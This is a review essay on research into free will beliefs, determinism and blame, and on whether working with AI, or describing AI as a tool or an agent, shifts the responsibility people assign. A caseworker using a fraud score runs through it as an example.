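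Monroe and colleagues ran four studies comparing people's general belief in free will with their view of what one particular person could choose. In Study 1, 1,080 people online rewrote 15 statements in their own words. Some received deterministic statements, such as that brain activity determines all behaviour, and the others received neutral scientific facts. The deterministic statements lowered average agreement with "I have free will" from 83 to 67 on a 100-point scale. Participants then did one of three tasks. Some could steal up to a dollar from someone they believed was another participant. The others learned that someone had stolen 80 cents, and either rated how much they blamed the thief or decided how much of the thief's pay to take away.

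The deterministic statements did not reliably change stealing (d = 0.08), blame (d = 0.06) or punishment (d = 0.13). The intervals reach about 0.3, so small effects remain possible, as they do in the meta-analysis of free will experiments. The statements may also have changed people's answers to one blunt question more than their beliefs, since scores on a longer free will questionnaire fell by only 0.21 standard deviations.

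In Study 2, the researchers approached 275 people on a public beach in Rhode Island. Most read one of six short arguments against free will, which drew on genes, brain scans, the Crick passage, determinism, a supercomputer that predicts the future, or destiny. The rest read an argument for free will or nothing at all. Blame for a fictional wrongdoer was about the same in every group. The groups were small, and even with all six arguments pooled, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. But 92 percent of participants were certain that the wrongdoer had the capacity for choice, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. Those who read a general argument against free will seem not to have applied it to the wrongdoer.

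Study 3 tested both influences in the same experiment. After rewriting the statements, 191 students watched a video of a game in which one player took $10 from her partner. In one version she chose how much to take, and in the other a die roll determined the amount. By a rough conversion of the published statistics, blame was about 1.2 standard deviations higher when she chose. The deterministic statements changed it by only about 0.2, which could easily be chance. The die is an extreme case, though, because a player who takes the amount set by a die roll has hardly done anything wrong. We can't infer from this result how people treat someone whose choice is only impaired.

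In Study 4, on impaired choice, 282 participants read about an assault by someone with no incapacity or a weak, moderate or strong one. Participants blamed the attacker less when the incapacity was greater, and more than half of that effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for how much choice they thought the attacker had. This fits the idea that people excuse an attacker because they see less choice, but it doesn't prove that idea, since participants who already felt lenient might have rated the attacker's choice lower to match.

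### Neurons and thoughts

If observers look for choice, the kind of mechanism in an explanation should matter. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, tested this with stories about a planet whose inhabitants, the Ertans, resemble humans. In both stories, earlier events completely cause everything an Ertan does. In one, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes cause each decision, and that these come from genes and the physical environment. In the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans cause each decision, and that these come from genes and upbringing. These are the results for the 49 students Nahmias counted:

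| Share who said that Ertans... | Neural story | Psychological story |
|---|---|---|
| act of their own free will | 18% | 72% |
| deserve credit or blame | 19% | 77% |

Both stories are equally deterministic, so determinism cannot explain the gap. Nahmias argues that people fear explanations in which the causes of an action bypass the person's conscious mental life. The neural story doesn't mention the Ertans' desires. Nothing in it rules out that Ertans have desires that affect what they do, but many readers seem to have concluded that the desires made no difference.

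The gap is probably smaller than the table suggests. Nahmias left out students who failed a check on whether they had understood that everything Ertans do is completely caused. About a third of those who read the neural story failed it, and three quarters of these said that Ertans have free will. Counting them would raise the 18 percent to nearly 40. In their comments, many of them refused to accept that brain chemistry and genes could explain everything Ertans do. A manager who hears "my brain did it" might reject that explanation in the same way. Readers of the psychological story may also have assumed that Ertans freely choose their desires, in which case they had not accepted determinism.

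### Why Bill is guilty in a world where nobody is

People's judgments about whether determinism alone excuses someone depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so each decision has to happen as it does. Universe B is the same except that human decisions are not completely caused. Over 90 percent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

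Some students then had to say whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 percent said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 percent said that Bill was fully morally responsible, which contradicts the first group's majority answer. For a shorter story in which Bill stabs his family, 50 percent said he was fully morally responsible.

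Nichols and Knobe suggested that people hold an incompatibilist theory but that anger at someone like Bill overrides it. In a further experiment, a clear majority said that a serial rapist in Universe A could be fully responsible, while most said that a habitual tax cheat there could not. Later research has again found a gap between answers to abstract and concrete questions, but little support for this explanation. *One more time* (Giraud, Neves Leal and Cova, 2023) reports that emotion accounts for very little of the variation in people's answers, and that replications comparing serious with minor wrongs have found a very small difference at best. People with emotional deficits also show the gap between abstract and concrete questions.

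In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe argues that clashes like this occur mainly within individuals rather than between people with different views. So a manager could sincerely say in a policy meeting that staff are just parts of a system and still blame the caseworker when the claimant's letter arrives.

### The bypassing account and its critics

*Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) explains the abstract answers differently, as the result of confusing determinism with bypassing, the idea that a person's thoughts, wishes and efforts make no difference to what she does. Determinism does not imply bypassing. Even if earlier events determined that John would order French fries, he may have ordered them because he wanted them, and he would have ordered something else had he wanted something else. But it is easy to misread "it had to happen" as "it would have happened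 whatever he wanted".

To test for this misreading, Murray and Nahmias gave some participants the description of Universe A and others a description of a universe that repeatedly restarts and always unfolds the same way. Participants rated statements such as "what a person wants has no effect on what they end up doing". The more they agreed with these statements, the less they attributed free will and responsibility to people (a correlation of −0.73), and this agreement statistically accounted for the difference in judgments between the two groups. If Murray and Nahmias are right, many of the 86 percent were rejecting responsibility in a world where wishes have no effect, which Nichols and Knobe did not mean to describe.

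Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, objected that the causation could run the other way. Someone might first decide that nobody in Universe A has free will, and then agree that people's wishes have no effect there to express that judgment. The statistics don't show which comes first, and Murray and Nahmias later found that their own data also fitted the reverse order.

Rose and Nichols tried to determine the causal order by comparing how well different causal models fit data from a new sample of 60 people. The model in which denying free will leads to bypassing answers fitted well, and the original bypassing model did not. But 60 people is a small sample for choosing between causal models, and the method cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

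In their other experiment, Rose and Nichols described deterministic universes in which someone makes a decision, someone does a sum, or an earthquake knocks over a tree. Almost nobody thought that the shaking has no effect on the tree, as they should have if determinism generally sounded like bypassing. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the bypassing statement was 4.75 for decisions, 3.50 for sums and 2.00 for trees. Of those who read about a decision, 47 percent said that people in that universe do not make decisions, and these participants agreed more with the bypassing statement than the others did. Rose and Nichols also mention an experiment by Knobe in which people tended to deny that a deterministic universe bypasses computers' programs and data. People seem to see a mechanistic description as a threat to human choice but not to the working of a program.

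Murray and Nahmias have some evidence that does not depend on correlations. When they added an explicit statement that wishes still have effects in Universe A, the share of participants who gave bypassing answers fell from 66 to 49 percent, and attributions of free will and responsibility rose, as the bypassing account predicts. Rose and Nichols reply that half the participants still saw bypassing after reading an explicit denial, which suggests that they find determinism without bypassing hard to imagine. Both processes could be at work in different people.

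Whether evidence can overturn an excuse may depend on which belief came first. Suppose a manager excuses a caseworker because he thinks her judgment had no effect on the payment. Evidence that it did should then lead him to blame her. But if he had already decided that nobody in her position is free, and only afterwards said that her judgment had no effect, the same evidence might not change his mind.

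### Time loops

Giraud and colleagues used time loops to describe determinism in a way that people would not confuse with bypassing. In the film *Groundhog Day*, for example, one day keeps restarting from the same state. Viewers expect everyone to repeat the same actions unless the hero intervenes. They also accept that the hero can change what people do by changing those people's minds, so the repetition does not suggest that people's wishes have no effect on their actions.

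Study 1 had 2,567 French-speaking participants, recruited largely through a philosophy YouTube channel. They read about Bob and Charlie, who accept money to shoot their neighbours in every loop unless someone intervenes. Bob always relents if the hero appeals to his humanity, and Charlie never does. In a different loop, where behaviour is partly random, Harry has a 50 percent chance of shooting his neighbour. Participants held the three men morally responsible at similar rates (92 percent for Bob, 93 percent for Charlie and 91 percent for Harry), so being impossible to persuade did not excuse Charlie and chance did not make Harry more responsible.

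The remaining studies recruited from the general public. One used a 30-year loop that began before the killer's birth, in case people thought he had freely formed his character before the loop started. Over 90 percent of the participants who expected him to kill in every loop still said he deserved blame. Two more studies stated that the same causes always bring the same consequences. Among participants who understood this, 89 percent blamed a killer and 96 percent blamed a man who stole a colleague's cheesecake. Eight percent saw bypassing in the killer's case and 25 percent in the thief's, and those who saw more of it tended to blame less.

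Critics including Thomas Nadelhoffer had raised a problem with earlier studies that also applies to these results. Participants may say they accept a deterministic story while still assuming that the character could break out of it. In the killer's case, 78 percent leaned towards agreeing with statements such as that he could have decided otherwise even if everything before the decision had been the same. Giraud and colleagues reply that "could" is ambiguous. When they asked participants what they meant, a majority chose the answer that he would have needed different desires, beliefs or character. Participants who rejected the critics' statements also blamed the killer about 90 percent of the time.

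The reply seems to show that determinism rarely excuses a particular wrongdoer. It doesn't establish Giraud and colleagues' conclusion that most people are compatibilists, because all five studies asked about particular people. Nichols and Knobe also found that most people blamed Bill, but they got the opposite answer when they asked the question in the abstract.

### "The score made me"

Suppose the caseworker changes her defence from "I only followed the score" to "the score made me do it". On the bypassing account, this excuses her only if the score left no room for her own judgment. If the software would have stopped the payment whatever she clicked, few people would blame her. If she took the score as good evidence of fraud and stopped the payment for that reason, the score influenced her through her judgment, as a colleague's advice would have. It was still a cause of her decision,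 but it does not excuse her. She might have a different defence, that she had good grounds to trust the tool.

Her ninety seconds per file and a manager who marks down overrides fall between these cases because they make it harder, but not impossible, for her to act on her own view. Observers should therefore blame her somewhat less, as they did the partly incapacitated attackers. She might also feel less responsible, as participants in the drone experiment did when they could select only one action, although feeling less responsible does not mean deserving less blame.

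A person's wishes can affect how responsible others hold her, even when she has no control over what she does. Nichols and Knobe describe an experiment by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley in which kidnappers give a man a drug that forces him to obey, then order him to do something immoral. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted to do it all along, but their ratings were low either way. By analogy, a caseworker who was glad to see a payment stopped might attract some blame even if the software made the decision and she could not change it.

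A harder case for the account is a caseworker who has enough time and full authority but stops every payment with a high score without opening the file. She never forms an opinion of the claimant that could affect what she does. That looks like bypassing, but nothing prevented her from reading the file. Most people would probably blame her, and I expect they would be right, because she could have used her own judgment and did not.

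An explanation that lowers a person's blame can count against them in other ways. The killer in Shariff and colleagues' story was rehabilitated, so readers did not have to worry about what he might do next, but a judge sentencing a real offender does. Evidence that a brain abnormality weakens the offender's self-control is a reason to blame him less, and possibly also to keep him locked up for longer. The caseworker takes a similar but smaller risk. If she convinces her manager that she cannot help following the score, he may forgive her for the stopped payment and then decide that someone else should review the scores.

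## Does working with AI make people see themselves as mechanisms?

When the caseworker says "I only followed the score", she may believe it. After a year of reviewing fraud scores, she might have come to think of herself as one more step in a calculation. If using AI tools changes how people see themselves in this way, that could in turn make them feel less responsible for their decisions.

*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Capraro argues that people notice that chatbots talk like humans and may infer that humans think like chatbots, although two systems can produce similar sentences in very different ways. Terms such as "training data" and "pattern completion" also give people a vocabulary for describing themselves. Capraro suggests that someone who sees an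 action as output generated from earlier input may stop asking about intention or negligence. These are hypotheses, and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet on how common the belief is or what effects it has.

Existing experiments measured related things, such as how strongly people believe in their own free will. In most of them, participants did not use AI to do a job.

### How free people think they are to begin with

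People seem to start with a generous view of their own freedom. *People believe they have more free will than others* (Pronin and Kugler, 2010) reports four experiments comparing how people see their own lives with how they see their peers'. Participants thought their own pasts and futures were harder to predict, and they saw more possible paths, good and bad, in their own futures. They also thought intentions and desires played a larger part in their own future actions than in their peers'.

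Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the experiment on predictability three times. Students rated how predictable three past events were, such as the choice of university, and three future ones, such as the choice of spouse, either for themselves or for someone close to them. In the original experiment, the difference between ratings for oneself and for the other person was very large (d = 1.08).

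| Replication | Participants | Who rated what | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, Hong Kong | 47 | Separate groups rated self and other | 0.84 | 0.23 to 1.46 |
| 1b, United States | 126 | Separate groups rated self and other | 0.30 | −0.05 to 0.66 |
| 2, United States | 424 | Separate groups rated self and other | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| 2, United States | 434 | Everyone rated both | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

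The effect looks real but about a third as large as first reported, and it disappeared when the same people rated both themselves and someone else. Chandrashekar and colleagues think this suggests that people fail to consider how others see their own lives, because a wish to flatter oneself should persist in a direct comparison. But people who see both questions together may also even out their answers to avoid looking vain.

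It is also unclear whether these ratings measure free will. A coin toss is unpredictable but involves no choice, and the usual free will questionnaires don't ask directly about unpredictability. At most, the replications suggest that the caseworker would find it slightly easier to believe that a colleague only followed the score than that she did so herself.

### Applicants judged by an AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that contact with AI lowers belief in free will. Italian volunteers applied for a job at an invented company, where either an AI or a human recruiter assessed them. In the pilot and Study 1, they only imagined this process, in which the human recruiter interviewed them or the AI analysed a CV and a video they had uploaded. In Study 2, they spent about 40 minutes in a text chat with a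 commercial recruiting chatbot, or with a person following the same script, and then learned that they had been rejected. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I have free will" from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants | Belief after AI recruiter | Belief after human recruiter | Approximate effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 128 | 4.88 | 5.51 | −0.56 |
| Study 1 | 225 | 5.12 | 5.41 | −0.31 |
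| Study 2 | 218 | 4.60 | 5.31 | −0.57 |

Rejection does not explain the drop. Half the participants in Study 1 got the job, and their belief in free will did not differ reliably from that of the participants who were rejected.

However, the effects are suspiciously large. Texts written to argue against free will lower the belief by only 0.29 on average, and it would be odd if a chat about someone's previous jobs did more. The participants may have been reporting how little control they had during the selection. They answered right after it, and their free will scores correlated strongly (0.51 to 0.71) with their answers to statements about it, such as "I would be in control of the events". An applicant could feel helpless in front of recruiting software and feel as free as before a few hours later. Gabbiadini and colleagues accept that the effect may be short-lived.

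In the pilot and Study 1, the applicants assessed by AI also had no conversation with anyone, which could by itself make a person feel powerless. Study 2 removed that difference. But the researchers dropped 62 of its 281 participants for failing checks on the experimental set-up, and if more of them came from one group than the other, the remaining groups may not be comparable.

Gabbiadini and colleagues explain the drop through self-objectification, or seeing oneself as a thing. Of these measures, it comes closest to a mechanistic self-view. The idea has a history outside AI research. *Nonhuman treatment reduces helping others* sets out the theory that people see themselves partly as others treat them, so someone treated as a tool may begin to feel like one. To measure self-objectification, Gabbiadini and colleagues asked participants how far they felt able to experience 18 mental states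 during the selection, including reasoning, desire and fear. Lower scores meant more self-objectification.

The pilot's results seem to contradict this scoring. They give an average of 5.11 for the AI group and 4.72 for the human group, and the paper concludes that the AI group objectified itself more, when by its own scoring the AI group did so less. The pilot's regression results suggest that the two labels were swapped. In those results, an AI recruiter lowers self-efficacy (confidence in handling the selection) by 0.64 points, and each point of self-efficacy goes with 0.51 more points on the mental-state score. The AI recruiter also has a small separate effect of −0.06. The total effect on the mental-state score is therefore

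−0.64 × 0.51 − 0.06 ≈ −0.39

This matches the gap between 5.11 and 4.72, but with the AI group lower, so the pilot probably supports its conclusion. Study 1 found no reliable effect on self-objectification (p = 0.105), while Study 2, which used the real chatbot, found a clear one (3.70 against 4.39).

According to Gabbiadini and colleagues, the AI recruiter lowers self-efficacy, which makes people see themselves as objects, and this lowers their belief in free will. The data fit this order, but participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so other orders could also fit, as in the dispute over bypassing. Even if the proposed order is correct, self-objectification accounts for only a small part of the effect in the pilot's analysis. Of the total drop of 0.62 points in free will belief, 0.38 was attributed to self-efficacy alone and only 0.10 to the path through self-efficacy and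 then self-objectification.

The participants were also in a different position from the caseworker, who can overrule the AI's score. An AI judged them, and they made no decision with its help. Their position was like that of the benefits claimant, who gets a score and cannot argue with it.

### Acting as if a machine had predicted you

People might also treat themselves as mechanisms without saying so, by acting as if a machine could already predict what they would do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, to test this on 1,305 people.

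In their version, Box A holds $1 and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only Box B. The contents are fixed before she chooses, and she is told that Box B holds the $3 only if an AI predicted she would take only Box B.

| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both | $4 | $1 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. Someone who reasons causally takes both, because her choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Someone who reasons evidentially treats her own choice as a clue to what the AI predicted. If she thinks the AI is right with probability p, she expects 3p dollars from taking only B and 1 + 3(1 − p) from taking both. Taking only B is then better if

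3p > 1 + 3(1 − p), which means p > 2/3

In both studies, some participants were told that an AI had predicted their choice, although no AI had. In Study 1, 41 percent of these participants gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had filled the box. In Study 2, the shares were 45 and 42 percent in the two AI groups and 15 percent in each random group. Across the two studies, being told of an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (interval 2.45 to 4.70).

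The results do not show that these people saw themselves as predictable machines. Participants in Study 2 thought, on average, that the AI would be right about 62 or 63 percent of the time, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. That is below two thirds, so someone with that estimate should have taken both boxes on either kind of reasoning. Those who gave up the dollar also rated the AI's accuracy about the same as those who kept it. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely people tied their actual choice to the one they had expected to make. They could not measure this for individuals, and a model that allowed for it fitted only slightly better than one in which everyone reasoned evidentially.

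Participants' explanations are mixed. One wrote that the AI had made it necessary to suppress a "desire for security" and commit to Box B. Others tried to outwit the AI, so they do not seem to have thought of themselves as machines. One of them took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict the safe choice of both boxes. If the AI did predict that, Box B was empty.

Two other results count against a mechanistic reading. People's beliefs about free will and determinism were not associated with what they chose, and in Study 3, predictions by human experts had a larger effect than predictions by AI. That study used hypothetical cases, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer had predicted loyalty. Participants gave up the sure benefit in 37 percent of cases with a human predictor, 27 percent with an AI and 11 percent with no prediction. Being predictable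 does not make someone a mechanism, since a friend can predict what she will order just by knowing what she likes.

The experiment is more worrying as evidence of how a program's predictions can influence people's choices. In Study 4, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the program always predicted "both", so that Box B was always empty, 31 percent still took only Box B in the last round. A caseworker who has seen a tool make mistakes may keep adjusting her choices to it, whatever she thinks about her own free will.

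### More mind in oneself, less in other people

People may also rate their own minds more highly after contact with AI. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own agency (the ability to do things) and experience (the ability to feel) before and after reading a language model's responses. Both ratings rose, while participants came to see agency and experience as less uniquely human. Ratings can rise when people answer a question again, whatever they read in between, so this is not strong evidence that chatbots make people feel more capable. But if the participants had come to see themselves as mechanisms, their ratings would be expected to fall. The increase is also at odds with a warning in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI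 in workplaces, that workers who see human qualities in AI may come to see themselves as less human by comparison.

There is better evidence about how people see others. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have emotions, people see it as more human and then come to see humans as more machine-like. In their third study, 651 people read about an AI therapist that responds to emotions, an AI that makes medical diagnoses or a simple program that summarises surveys. They then rated people in general on descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The therapist group gave higher ratings than the survey program group (3.13 against 2.77, d = 0.26). The diagnostic AI had no reliable effect, though participants thought it more able to think and plan than the survey program. This result suggests that a fraud score would not make claimants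 seem less human to a caseworker, but a chatty assistant that expresses sympathy might.

The effect can also reverse. In Study 2, participants watched a humanoid robot either dancing, which made it seem to have more of a mind, or running an obstacle course. The dancing robot made people in general seem less human (d = 0.32). But when participants had also read that the robot had infrared and X-ray vision, it made people seem more human (d = −0.37), presumably because the robot was now too unlike a person to weaken the distinction between humans and robots.

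These changes in perception were associated with harsher treatment. In Study 4, 280 participants read about dehumanizing conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between gift cards from Amazon and Costco. Of those who had first read that AI understands emotions well, 65 percent chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of those who had read that it does not. Kim and McGill also cite research in which people wanted harsher punishment for those they saw as less human. So a manager who starts to see staff as machines may not become more forgiving, even though Greene and Cohen hoped that accepting a mechanistic view of behaviour would make the public more forgiving.

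None of this is evidence of how people see themselves. Kim and McGill asked about strangers and people in general, and a person may well think that others act automatically while making an exception for herself.

### People who do their work with AI

Penn State describes an experiment that is closer to the caseworker's situation because it involved using AI for a task. Participants wrote a text by themselves, worked on it actively with AI, or copied and pasted the AI's answer. Copying reduced their feelings of ownership over the result by nearly 20 percent. But people who paste in someone else's text are right to feel that it is less their own, and they can feel this without seeing their own minds differently. The researchers asked about ownership, confidence and meaning, not about free will.

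The first link is therefore unproven for people who make decisions with AI, since nobody has shown that using a tool like the fraud score makes them see themselves as mechanisms. There is fair evidence that an AI recruiter lowers applicants' belief in their own free will for a few minutes. Even if the fraud score had a similar effect on its users, the experiments on free will belief give little reason to expect them to act differently.

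None of the experiments on recruiters, predictions or perceptions of mind measured how responsible participants felt for a decision. People may also hand over responsibility without seeing themselves differently. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, mentions a study in which users often left chatbots to confront harmful content. They may have thought the chatbot would deal with it, as Darley and Latané's students may have thought the other listeners would.

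## What changes when an AI is described, or describes itself, as a machine

The way an AI is described could shift responsibility even if the person using it doesn't see herself any differently. The words "I am only a statistical model" on the caseworker's screen describe the tool, but they might still change how responsible she thinks she is for the mistake, or how responsible her manager thinks she is.

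### Three predictions

One prediction is that calling an AI a tool shifts responsibility back to people, because it makes no sense to blame a calculator. But those people include the caseworker, the office, the developers and even the claimant, and we can't tell from this reasoning which of them would be assigned the AI's share.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where blame goes when people cannot assign it to an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a business's data. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again.

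One juror first gave 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The juror's second answer, which gave the AI no share, was 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. If the company had taken over its system's share, the split would have been 10, 55 and 35. In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because every remaining share grows if a juror keeps the same proportions. After allowing for that, the figure was 27 percent.

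The jurors received a rule of law, not a description of how the AI works. They also all received it, so some may have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that blame will pass to the company once jurors can no longer blame the machine.

A second prediction is that tool language helps users avoid responsibility. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that people treat an AI adviser as a "non-responsible tool" and blame it anyway ("the AI said so"), which excuses both the user and the institution. On this view, the on-screen wording protects the caseworker from blame because the score looks like a neutral calculation that no sensible person would overrule.

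It seems inconsistent to blame something that one considers a mere tool, but people do it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm done by AI programs, robots or humans in medicine and war. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the machines' awareness of their actions at only 0.54, but their responsibility at 1.48 and the punishment they deserved at 1.42. Most of them doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved. People also gave an AI driving assistant part of the responsibility while calling it a tool, according to Neuroscience News' *Who’s to Blame?*

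The third prediction is that calling an AI a machine has no effect. Most people already know that ChatGPT or a fraud-scoring tool is software, so a reminder may not change what they think.

### "As a large language model..."

*As a Large Language Model* (Banks, 2025) reports the experiment closest to what the caseworker sees on screen. Its 800 participants evaluated an exchange between a user and ChatGPT, in which ChatGPT either did or did not use the phrase "As a large language model". The exchange also varied in topic (natural or technical) and framing (creative or logical), for a total of eight versions.

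The main finding was a weak interaction between the phrase and the topic, which Banks calls a mild "stay in your lane" effect. Reminding people that ChatGPT is a machine seems to help it slightly on some topics, presumably the technical ones, and hurt it slightly on others. If half the participants saw the phrase, the experiment had about an 80 percent chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so it should have detected a large one.

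The reported outcomes were opinions of ChatGPT and its responses, and the participants only observed and had no decision to make. The experiment therefore tested the link between an AI's self-description and what people think of the AI. Someone might rate a poem about the sea lower because the phrase is grating, without having any view on who would be responsible for acting on ChatGPT's advice.

No published experiment seems to have varied whether an AI describes itself as a machine and then asked its user how responsible they felt for a decision. The remaining evidence is about descriptions of AI given by other people. The studies that measured responsibility asked participants how they attributed it, not how responsible they felt.

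### A tool or an artist

In October 2018 Christie's sold the portrait *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500. The Paris collective Obvious had made it with machine learning, and told reporters that an artificial intelligence had created art. None of the money went to the researchers who invented the method or to Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer whose published code Obvious had apparently reused.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used a similar story in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* to test whether the way people talk about an AI changes who gets the credit. In their first study, participants who saw the AI as more human-like also gave it more responsibility for the picture. This was only a correlation, so in a second study the researchers randomly assigned about 320 people to read about either an AI tool used by an artist or an AI artist. In some versions the picture sold at a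 prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

Participants who read the tool version gave more responsibility to the artist using the AI (d ≈ 0.38, by a rough conversion of the published statistics). They gave less to the AI (d ≈ −0.29) and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm (d ≈ −0.35). The pattern was similar when they divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans, and it did not depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. In both versions, participants gave the artist more responsibility than the curator who chose the picture, the technologist or the people whose work had trained the algorithm.

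This supports only half of the first prediction. Describing the AI as a tool shifted responsibility back to the user but also away from the developer. If the same happened in the benefits office, the on-screen wording would leave the caseworker with more of the blame and leave less with the company that sold the tool, which may also have written that wording.

However, the two versions differed in what happened as well as in wording. The artist operated the AI in the tool version, whereas the AI acted by itself in the other. Readers who gave the tool-using artist more credit may have done so because he did more of the work. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI's agent-like behaviour from that of the human-like language.

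Separating them would require a story in which an AI acts by itself but the narrator describes it in mechanical terms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call such a system an "agentic tool" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. It pursues goals with some autonomy, but people set its objectives and limits, and the term does not imply that it has human-like intentions. This description fits many current AI systems better than either version of the art story does.

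### Changing only the grammar

Small changes in grammar can alter how much people blame a human. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, people read about Mrs. Smith, who sets fire to a tablecloth while reaching for a napkin. Those who read that "she toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than those who read that "the candle toppled".

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) applies the same idea to AI, with the events held almost constant. In the story, a company releases a chatbot called Dr. A.I., which gives out a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who follow the advice end up in hospital, and one dies. In the agent version Dr. A.I. "made an error" and "recommended" the cure, while in the instrument version the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 students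 who passed a memory check gave these average ratings, from 1 to 100:

| Responsibility of... | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages are almost the same. For the AI, the difference is about 0.02 standard deviations, with a rough interval from −0.33 to 0.38. The positive result appears only when the analysis accounts for experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version, while those with more experience did not (p = 0.032). The researchers suggest that people who know little about AI have no mental model of how it works and so adopt the one the wording implies.

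That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The median student rated their AI experience at 10 out of 100, so most of the sample were novices, and the most experienced quarter was only 30 people. The researchers also analysed three outcomes and chose among several models for each, which makes a p-value of 0.032 less convincing.

The paper also concludes that agent wording leads people in general to hold companies less responsible, but on average, people held companies slightly more responsible when the wording was used. The conclusion rests on a coefficient from a model that includes an interaction with experience. Such a coefficient normally describes people at one level of experience, not the average person. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a company can avoid blame by using agent wording.

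### Eight pages about AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of wording. They recruited Americans with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of seven or eight pages.

Four of the packets came from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. The researchers edited each set of articles into a human-like and a mechanistic version. For the mechanistic version, they replaced verbs associated with people and rewrote sentences so that people used the AI instead of the AI acting. For example, readers of the human-like version read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while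 readers of the mechanistic version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, Doomsday, collected warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers used it to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views.

To measure how participants assigned responsibility, the researchers described six harms before the reading and six comparable ones after it. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible, with no ties. In one case, which resembles the caseworker's, a city employee puts an AI system's inaccurate summary of public feedback into a briefing without noticing the errors, and the city spends money on the wrong repairs. On average, participants ranked the user most responsible and the AI least.

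Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence:

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if wording has no effect / probability of the data if it has one

A value of 1 favours neither side. By convention, values above 3 are moderate evidence for no effect, values above 10 are strong evidence, and values between one third and 3 are inconclusive. These are the results for responsibility:

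| Ranking of... | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 2.64 | 1.55 | 6.67 |
| The developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| The AI system | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |

When both technologies were analysed together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three rankings. Someone who began with even odds that wording affects the user's ranking should now be about 87 percent confident that it does not (6.67 / 7.67). For language models alone, the same person should be only about 73 percent confident, which is why that result counts as inconclusive.

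The pooled figure for the user also averages opposite results for the two technologies. For language models, participants moved the user 0.11 places towards "most responsible" after reading the mechanistic description and 0.05 places after the human-like one. For recommendation systems, they moved the user 0.02 places away from "most responsible" after the mechanistic description and 0.06 places towards it after the human-like one. By a rough conversion, mechanistic wording raised the responsibility assigned to the user, relative to human-like wording, by 0.12 standard deviations for language models (interval −0.09 to 0.34) and lowered it by 0.16 for recommendation systems (interval −0.37 to 0.04). Both differences could easily be due to chance, but they nearly cancel when averaged, so the pooled result is less reassuring about chatbots than it looks.

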